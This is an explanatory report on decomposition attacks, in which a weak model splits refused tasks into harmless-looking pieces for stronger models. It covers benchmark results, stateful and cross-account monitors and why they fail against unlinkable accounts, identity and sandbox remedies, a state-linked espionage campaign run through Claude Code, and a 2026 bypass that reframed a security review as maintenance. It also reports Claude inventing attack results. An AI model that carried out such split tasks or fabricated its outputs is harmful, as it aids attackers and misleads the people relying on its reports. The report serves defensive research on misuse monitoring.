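An attacker has no reason to split a task that the strong model would do anyway. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, point out that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks in the earlier paper. Those tasks are therefore unsuitable for testing newer models, though this doesn't undermine the original result, since the Claude 3 models did refuse them.

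The paper, first circulated as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, defines uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model completes 30% of the tasks alone and 50% with help, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

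To measure this, the researchers built a set of questions called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. Each question had to meet three conditions:

- Weak models get it wrong, because otherwise the strong model has nothing to add.
- Strong models with safeguards refuse it, because otherwise the attacker could just ask.
- Strong models without such safeguards can answer it, because otherwise a failed attack might only mean that the question was too hard.

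Only about 1% of the candidate questions survived these filters, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions about biology. There is also a smaller set about cybersecurity.

The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, and each attack could make at most 12 calls to the strong model per question. The table compares asking directly, the best of four jailbreak methods, and the better of two versions of the decomposition attack.

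| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition outperformed jailbreaks by the widest margin on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. Developers who judge their safeguards only by how well they withstand jailbreaks can therefore overestimate their protection against misuse.

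However, the jump from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates what GPT-5 contributed. A refusal scores zero, but guessing among four options would score about 25%. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions and answered all the parts itself, it scored between 28% and 33%. GPT-5 therefore added roughly 20 points, which is still substantial.

GPT-5 answered only 48% of the parts, even though they were designed to look harmless. When the researchers split questions that strong models answer willingly, accuracy went down. Splitting evidently doesn't make questions easier, so the gain on the refused questions must come from getting answers the model would otherwise withhold.

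Uplift on the cybersecurity questions was smaller, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them. Fifty questions is a small sample, and the answer counted as correct for each is the one that three strong models agreed on, which could be wrong. Choosing the right option is also much easier than carrying out a biological or cyber attack.

### Tests with newer models

In September 2026, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, a version of the experiment in which the weak model runs the whole job and queries the strong one when it gets stuck. They call this "capability laundering". The arrangement resembles Anthropic's advisor tool, except that here the weak model controls what the strong one sees.

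For the cyber tests, the researchers selected tasks that the strong model could solve but refused under a stricter policy they had added. They included only tasks that the weak model had failed three times, using the same supporting software but no outside help. CyBench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench asks for working exploits against flaws in real software. The table shows how many of the selected tasks each weak model solved with help.

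| Weak model | CyBench with GPT-5.5 | CyBench with Opus 4.8 | BountyBench with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |

Some of these successes could be luck, since a model that fails three times may succeed on the fourth or fifth try, but luck probably doesn't explain 8 out of 14. The differences between the weak models suggest that using help well is a separate skill. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of BountyBench's 43 tasks alone, but GPT-5.5 helped Gemma solve three more and Qwen none.

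The bigger problem is that the refusals came from the added policy. With only OpenAI's own safeguards, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of CyBench's 43 tasks when the researchers asked it directly, so a real attacker would not have needed to split those tasks. The cyber results are good evidence that splitting can defeat a refusal policy, but weak evidence about how much splitting adds to what attackers can already get from these products.

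The biology tests are more realistic in this respect, because GPT-5.5's safeguards consistently blocked the direct requests. An expert wrote scoring rubrics for eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 out of 100 alone, 75.3 with software that organised its work and gave it information about the rubric, and 83.1 when it could also consult GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 therefore accounts for about 8 of the 21 points gained, though all 21 would have seemed to come from it without the middle measurement.

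Consultation helped most with steps that overlap with ordinary laboratory science. It helped least where a request was likely to reveal its purpose, and on one step it made no difference. Uplift also tended to be lower on steps where GPT-5.5's classifiers blocked many consultations. Checking individual requests therefore reduces the harm but doesn't stop the attack.

Grok-4.3 assigned these scores and was also one of the consultants. Its help led to the same average score as GPT-5.5's, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own work. A more serious concern is that a high score may not mean a plan would work. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier keyword-based rubric caught only 10.5% of the mistakes inserted into chemistry answers. The Microsoft team's rubrics were more detailed, but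 they also assessed text, not whether anyone could carry out the plan.

### If the parts are available elsewhere

Much of what the strong models supplied was ordinary technical knowledge that people can also find in textbooks or through a search engine. Withholding what an attacker can easily get elsewhere protects nobody. This is the best reason to measure uplift over the weak model instead of only counting the harmful tasks a combination completes.

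That uplift sometimes disappeared when Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with larger open-weight models. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, although Gemini 2.5's help added 12 points. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% to 78% with GPT-5's help. The questions had been selected because small models found them too hard, but an attacker with a better free model could already answer most of them.

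In other cases, the strong model's contribution is harder to replace. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-weight models on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The training closed about 39% of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its safeguards. Training on a similar amount of textbook material, or on the weak model's own answers, gave small gains or made the model worse.

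This test of the objection is useful but incomplete, because the textbooks were at school and undergraduate level and a determined attacker could use research papers. The baseline in Brown and colleagues' formula is similarly limited, because it is a weak model prompted directly, not a person with a search engine.

The baseline also keeps rising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones, so an ability that gives an attacker uplift now may be freely available months later.

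Better weak models don't necessarily make combinations less dangerous, though. They need less help, but as the two Gemma models show, they can also use help better. Even a weak model that knows as much as the strong one may benefit from the strong model's help, because the developer's hardware is faster. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose computer produces one token per second while the developer's produces 100.

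### A real campaign that split its tasks

Attackers already split tasks outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

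The group's software had Claude divide each attack into technical tasks for other copies of Claude. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for genuine security companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. It is hard to know how much the splitting and the lie each contributed to their success.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. The company could see only the group's use of Claude and doesn't mention the group using a weaker model without safeguards. The case is therefore evidence that attackers split tasks, but not that they combine models as the experiments did.

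Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. Over about ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them. An attacker who needs only a few answers from the strong model, and does everything else on a private computer, would leave much less activity to detect.

### What a gatekeeper learns from a harmless part

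A gatekeeper's approval of a subtask shows, at best, that the answer is acceptable by itself, not that the whole task is safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the underlying argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether a use is harmful depends on the context, which an attacker can keep from the model.

This is a particular problem for escalation, because honest users' systems also escalate single parts of a task without context. The gatekeeper could ask for the whole conversation, as the advisor tool does automatically, but that helps only if the harmful purpose appears in it. In these experiments, the weak model does not reveal the purpose to the strong model.

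Blocking more of the parts means refusing more harmless requests, and it may not be enough. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested the classifier system introduced by Sharma and colleagues, and it refused 99.92% of their harmless questions about making organic chemicals. They still achieved about the same gain by training the weak model on chemistry-related answers that the system allowed.

Jones and colleagues suggest looking for harmful results where they appear, for instance by having code-sharing sites remove code with deliberate flaws. This would be costly and would miss anything the attacker never uploads. The developer of the strong model can't check the finished work either, because the weak model assembles it on the attacker's computer. But the developer has a record of the questions that reached the strong model, and a stateful monitor can look for a pattern in them if it can identify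 which ones belong together.

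## What monitoring across accounts catches and what it misses

The simplest way to decide which requests belong together is to group them by account. Brown and colleagues did this in their 2025 benchmark, which assumes that a developer can follow each user under a stable identifier, keep a buffer of past requests and answers, and block the user once there is enough evidence. This can work against an attacker who spreads a task over many conversations on one account, but the buffer starts empty if the attacker opens a new account.

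### One account, many sessions

Separate sessions help attackers even when they don't open new accounts. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects, one for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords) and one for an incendiary device. They counted a run as a success if it produced at least half of what the project needed. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts arrived in one prompt, 26% when they arrived over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. For at least two of the models, splitting the project made no meaningful difference.

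Magnet, the monitor they propose, keeps an inventory for each user ID. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a language model reads what the assistant produced and marks which components it contains. The marks for session j form a row of ones and zeros, v_j, and the inventory V combines the rows:

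V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n

A component enters the inventory the first time it appears and stays there. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a set share of the components listed for any one attack. It doesn't read the user's explanations, because a user who lies about why they want a login form still gets the form.

In a test with 336 scenarios, a detector that judged every session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and Magnet caught 75.0%. A third detector, which picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together, caught 72.0%. The published percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, in which case Magnet caught only five more attacks than the third detector. Looking across sessions clearly helped, but the test is too small to show that an inventory is the best way to do it.

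The same calculation puts Magnet's false alarms at six of the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. The rate could rise over time because the inventory never shrinks. A web developer who builds login forms and automated emails might eventually complete most of the phishing list. Magnet also detects only attacks that an expert has already broken down. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker stays on one user ID, but they suggest that an attacker might find it harder to spread requests across different payment details, device fingerprints or IP addresses.

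### Grouping requests from strangers

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, looked for related requests across accounts. They first built a test attack in which a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, had the whole task and gave pieces of it to copies of the stronger GPT-5.2. Each copy worked in a separate conversation, as if for a different user, without access to the full goal.

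The test used ten hard problems from CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles also used in the Microsoft experiments on combining models. The weak model solved none of them alone. When it directed the stronger copies, it solved 40.0%, or 36.7% if the pieces it sent concealed their purpose, so concealment lowered the attacker's success rate only slightly. But a more capable model, GLM-5, solved 90% of them alone and did no better when it sent helpers pieces that concealed their purpose. An attacker who had GLM-5 would hardly need GPT-5.2 for these tasks.

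A standard stateless monitor caught nearly every attack that was split into pieces within a single conversation, but only about 20% when the pieces were in separate conversations.

The new monitor begins with the same check. A language model reads each request, x_t, with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score, s_t, between 0 and 1. Another model turns the text into an embedding, e_t, a list of d numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor compares this list with the centre, c_j, of each existing group of requests and picks the closest match:

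j* = the j for which ⟨e_t, c_j⟩ is largest

The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the best match is too weak, the request starts a new group.

The monitor keeps each group's suspicious requests, without duplicates, ranks them by score, and adds up the highest few scores. Suppose it blocks a single request at 0.9 and reviews a group when its top five scores add up to 2.5. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.5, would pass individually but together trigger a review. A single request can also trigger a review if its score is high but below the blocking threshold.

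When a request triggers a review, a language model reads it alongside the most suspicious earlier requests in its group and decides whether to allow it. The model's instructions give more weight to a pattern across sessions than to repetition within one. All other requests go through.

### Why most users notice no delay

Brown and colleagues write the cost of handling one request as

T_t = O(1) + O(d·M_t + M_t log M_t) + q_t·C_cc

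O notation describes how the amount of computation grows, ignoring constant factors. The O(1) term is the standard monitor's computation, which doesn't depend on the amount of earlier traffic. M_t is the number of groups, so d·M_t is the computation for comparing the new embedding with every group's centre, and M_t log M_t is the computation for sorting the results. C_cc is the computation for the final review, and q_t is 1 if the request triggers a review and 0 if it doesn't.

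The monitor needs less computation because it compares each request with groups instead of with every earlier conversation. With 30,000 conversations in 500 groups, it makes 500 comparisons per request. Regrouping everything from scratch would mean comparing about 450 million pairs each time a request arrived.

The review is the slow step, but few requests go through it (q_t is nearly always 0). In the tests, about 99% of traffic had little extra delay. The remaining users must wait for the review, and some of them will be honest people whose question resembled another user's.

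### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers had no access to a real service's traffic, so they randomly mixed the attack conversations into recorded conversations with coding and web agents, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted a campaign (all the pieces of one attack) as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
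|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the same rate of false refusals, the study shows a gain of roughly ten percentage points over the standard monitor. The improvement is not from 20% to 85%, because the standard monitor does much better here than the 20% in the earlier test.

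The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At the 4.30% setting, it stepped in after 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Missed campaigns count at their full length, so the difference reflects both how many attacks each monitor caught and how early it caught them.

According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. Harmless requests with middling scores probably fill up the same groups as the attack. A real service is likely to have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the tests don't show how many attacks the monitor would catch at that scale.

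Six people who could see all of the monitor's scores and groups then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that the pieces of one attack could be split across neighbouring groups, leaving too little evidence in any one of them. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in a group's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems.

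Brown and colleagues were surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which it did because people working on a jailbreak tend to try variants of it from several accounts. They still conclude that stateful monitoring "helps to catch but does not solve" distributed misuse.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a better trade-off in *TwinGate*, even though they assumed that the service has no usable account information. They trained one model to place the pieces of a harmful plan close together even when they concern different subjects. A second model, which they left unchanged, suppresses flags on harmless requests that only share a topic. In their test, the system caught more than 76% of harmful plans and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Four months later, first author Bowen Sun and other colleagues published a study on why results like this may not hold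 up.

### Two worlds that look the same

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three accounts. One account asks for A, another for B and the third for C, and the three answers together complete a harmful task. A single attacker might control all three accounts and combine the answers on a private computer, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who each wanted one answer.

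In both worlds, the service receives the same words from the same accounts in the same order, so any monitor will make the same decisions. If it allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first world. If it blocks one, it stops the attack in the first world but turns away an honest user in the second.

Better recognition of dangerous content doesn't remove this problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it works. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless records. This is a large improvement for requests that show some sign of harm. But the model's internal activity would also be identical in the two worlds, and the proof by Sun and colleagues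 explicitly covers such signals.

The proof holds even if the service sees the full history of requests, knows exactly which accounts it can link, has unlimited computing power and knows precisely which function each answer provides. However, it assumes that the service has to decide before it releases an answer and has no independent evidence, such as a verified identity or a record of what users did with earlier answers.

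The attacker can't complete the task with their own model, and the service refuses the task when asked for it directly. But the service would allow each piece of the task by itself, and the attacker can use accounts that the service can't link to each other.

### How harmless users change the price

If harmless users want the same pieces as the attacker, and nothing visible distinguishes the two, Sun and colleagues can calculate the best possible defence. When the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, it is

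S = max(0, 1 − B/D)

S is the attacker's success rate on the least protected task. B is the number of harmless requests the service is willing to block on average, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. The service needs to withhold only one piece per task, so it keeps D low by choosing the piece the fewest harmless users want.

The researchers' dataset has 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions that the attacks need. Stopping every attack would mean blocking D = 1,998 of them, or 17.5%. If the service could block at most 1% of them, or about 114, the attacker would still succeed 94% of the time.

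These figures apply when each harmless user arrives through a new account, as the attacker does. If the people who want a particular function instead keep returning through the same recognisable accounts, the service can trust those accounts and block newcomers. This stops every attack in the dataset but also blocks about 0.8% of the harmless requests. Sun and colleagues also sampled groupings between these extremes, for which the attacker's median success rate was 80% with the 1% cap.

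A monitor could therefore work well for a business service with long-standing customers and badly for a public chatbot where anyone can open a new account. The formula also supports Wybitul's point that access controls must restrict at least one part that a harmful project needs. The rarer that part is in honest work, the fewer people the restriction affects.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues also tested actual monitors. They built 91 programming tasks with harmful cybersecurity purposes, which they ran only in a local sandbox. The harmless requests included some for the same functions and 1.5 million unrelated ones. The researchers compared ten policies, including one with no defence and one that was given the exact function each request provided. Each policy could block no more than 1% of the harmless requests for the same functions and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. Most of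 the tasks were used for training and tuning, so the main results come from 21 of them.

The table shows some of the results when the attacker had one attempt at each piece. The last row is a reference case and is not one of the ten.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests for the same functions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptation of TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
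| Adaptation of the monitor by Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Matching requests to known functions | 93.9% | 1.42%, over the cap |
| Exact knowledge of each request's function | 0% | 22.3%, over the cap |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

None of the ten policies stopped a useful share of the attacks while staying within the caps. On 11 unfamiliar task families with many matching harmless requests, every policy within the caps let all attacks through by the second attempt.

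The practical monitors' low scores deserve some caution. The adaptation of Brown and colleagues' design used a much smaller reviewing model than a real service would probably choose, and it blocked nothing once tuned to the caps. The TwinGate adaptation processed less than 5% of a typical request. Fixing this improved its recognition of the relevant functions, but it still blocked nothing within the caps.

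The data also had a flaw, which the researchers found themselves. The harmless requests began with long background passages, and four of the policies relied on models that read only the first 400 characters, so those models almost never reached the question.

The policy with exact knowledge avoids these problems, but it still had to block 22.3% of the matching harmless requests to stop the attacks. The gap between that policy and the last row is the study's best evidence that the information a monitor lacks is who receives the answers.

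This is compatible with the gains that Brown and colleagues measured. In their traffic, the pieces of an attack resembled one another more than they resembled most of the harmless conversations around them, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately chose harmless requests that closely matched the pieces. How closely each test matches a real service depends on how often honest users ask for the same things as attackers, and public records of conversations don't show who combines answers.

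### What it costs to know more about users

Sun and colleagues name remedies but don't test them. Some would give the service independent evidence about who is behind its accounts, and others would limit what users can combine.

Anthropic's experience with distillation suggests that a developer can link accounts when an operation is large enough. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in one campaign, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. A decomposition attack may need only a handful of requests, which gives the developer much less evidence for linking accounts.

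The same case shows how linking accounts can go wrong. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Treating that network as one user would have combined the histories of unconnected people. Banning accounts one at a time didn't work well either, because new ones replaced them.

Identity documents provide a stronger link, and developers already ask for them in some cases. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical government photo ID, not a digital or temporary paper one, and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as for an appeal. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that OpenAI may ask for a government ID and makes no exceptions.

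These rules exclude people without suitable documents and carry the surveillance risk that Wybitul warned about. They would also miss a group of verified people who share their answers.

A less intrusive option is a credential that proves someone is a distinct person without naming them. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a system in which each issuer aims to give every person only one credential. The person has a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the issuer nor other services can trace it. An AI developer could use this to recognise a user who opened a second account.

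By design, though, two developers couldn't tell that the same person was using both their models. People might also obtain credentials from several issuers, or use someone else's. If a government is the issuer, it may be able to force services to hand over their records, which the paper treats as a risk the system must resist.

### Making new accounts expensive

A service can also let users stay anonymous but require a fee, a deposit or a waiting period for each new account. Fake accounts can currently be very cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, in the year to July 2025, vendors charged an average of $0.26 to get a fake account past a text-message check in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. These prices are for online platforms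 generally, so they are a poor guide to the cost of an account that has passed an AI developer's stricter checks.

At those rates, 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200 in the United States and $118,000 in Japan, while five would cost about $1.30 and $25. Higher prices could discourage large-scale distillation, but they would barely affect someone who needs a few answers for a serious attack. A fee high enough to stop that person would also keep out students and users in poorer countries. A waiting period is fairer to people with little money, but it delays every honest newcomer and wouldn't stop a patient attacker.

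### Limiting what people can do with an answer

Limited authorisation means approving a user only for a particular job. The clinic's programmer might get permission to test the login page on a copy of the clinic's site, using only the tools the test requires. If the account also asked about another company's payment system, the service could refuse without guessing who else was involved.

Users would have less flexibility. Security researchers often don't know at the start what they will need, and each change of plan could mean another application. This would be hardest for small organisations, which rarely have staff to handle the paperwork. The developer would also need to learn more about the user's work, some of which may be confidential.

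The remaining option is to control where the answer goes. The restricted model could write the exploit and run it in the developer's own sandbox, then report to the programmer whether the login page failed and how to repair it. The exploit would never leave the sandbox, so nobody could combine it with answers from other accounts. This addresses the two-worlds problem more directly than the other remedies, because the developer no longer has to infer what would happen to the exploit after releasing it.

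The clinic would have to upload its code and perhaps some of its data, and trust the developer to protect them. A security tester who needs the exploit to convince a client, or to check that a repair worked on the real system, would find the service much less useful. The service also suits code better than knowledge, because an explanation of how a virus infects a cell is useful only if the user can read it, and the developer can't control what they combine it with afterward.

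## The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and how a bypass is graded

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government took control of who could use them. Anthropic withdrew both models that evening. It could offer Mythos to some organisations again from 26 June, and it returned Fable to the public on 1 July. The cause was a reported bypass of Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and the AI industry had no agreed way to measure severity.

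### From Amazon's warning to the order

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. On the evening of 11 June, it told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the findings. The NSA replied that it was possible to remove Fable's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

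On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to do so but no details of the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, though a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

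### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order did not ban the models, so Americans could legally have gone on using both.

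The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Blocking users abroad would therefore not have been enough. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A passport check would not have settled every case, since the rules don't count lawful US residents as foreign. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, where Anthropic may not know who they are.

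A restriction on foreigners is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) offers one possible explanation. Its source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would explain why the order covered Mythos even though Anthropic had already vetted its users. But the claim rests on one unnamed source, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak and the order.

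The legal basis was uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department restricted people from every country by relying on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China. It also argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply probably hasn't received any controlled technology, because they never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could argue that access makes distillation possible, but the essay replies that the rules don't treat sharing finished software as releasing its source code, even though people can reconstruct the code with difficulty. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar case against the order.

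### How access returned

The restricted model, Mythos 5, came back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to organisations on a government-approved list, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. This order makes sense if the government wanted to know who the users were, because it could name every organisation with access to Mythos but not the millions of people who might use Fable.

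The arrangement added a second gatekeeper after Anthropic's own, so an organisation that Anthropic trusted could still be missing from the government's list. Anthropic was not the only company affected. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had promised to give officials early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for government research. It was still coordinating with the government on which other partners would get Mythos.

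Four members of Congress, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, who would decide when to restore access, and whether other models had the same capability. An administration official had already partly answered the last question, telling Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That standard is based on how much a model could do if its safeguards failed, whereas Anthropic was asking what this bypass had released.

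### How serious the bypass was

The Amazon researchers gave the models code that contained security flaws. Fable refused to review it for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. It identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models tested could write the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's cheapest class. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability specific to Mythos.

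Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and agreed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as normal defensive work and says the researchers needed several manual steps to get test scripts from the model. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the signatories argued Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

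Administration officials gave Fox Business a very different account (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal and said officials had given no details when they first called.

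Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the results in the Amazon report, but it can't show the limits of the technique. If researchers try a bypass on easy flaws, weaker models will find those flaws too, whether or not the same bypass would let Fable find flaws that only it can find. A better test would apply the technique to code where Opus 4.8 finds no flaws and count the flaws Fable finds. Neither side has published such a test. The NSA may have had stronger evidence than Amazon's report, but the government released none of it.

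Moussouris's account is evidence against the claim that the bypass unlocked everything. Mythos became known for linking several flaws into a complete attack, and nothing she describes comes close to that. However, she doesn't mention seeing the other five companies' findings, and officials distrusted her because Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer.

Anthropic's first description also made the finding sound milder than its later one did. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* referred to "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and didn't mention the exploit. Moussouris says the researchers had also planted new flaws in some of the code. Officials who had only hours to decide had good reason not to rely on a developer's assessment of its own product, and a request for a short pause was reasonable. The order is harder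 to defend because it gave no reasons, which left Anthropic without a clear account of what it had to fix.

### What the new classifier blocks

The classifier that Anthropic trained before restoring Fable blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

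The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence about how the classifier handles others. It is also hard to interpret without the classifier's false-positive rate, because a classifier that blocked every request to repair code would score 100%. Anthropic didn't say how much more often the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests.

Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. The benefit of blocking these particular requests is also doubtful, because they go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. Unless Opus's own safeguards prevent this, the user may get much the same help.

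In September, Anthropic relaxed its rules on finding flaws, so Fable's users no longer need a bypass to get most of what the Amazon researchers got.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater scores each finding on four factors.

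| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | A single flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does an attack take once someone knows the technique? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
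| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work or remains confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak's capability gain is lower if it produces many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones.

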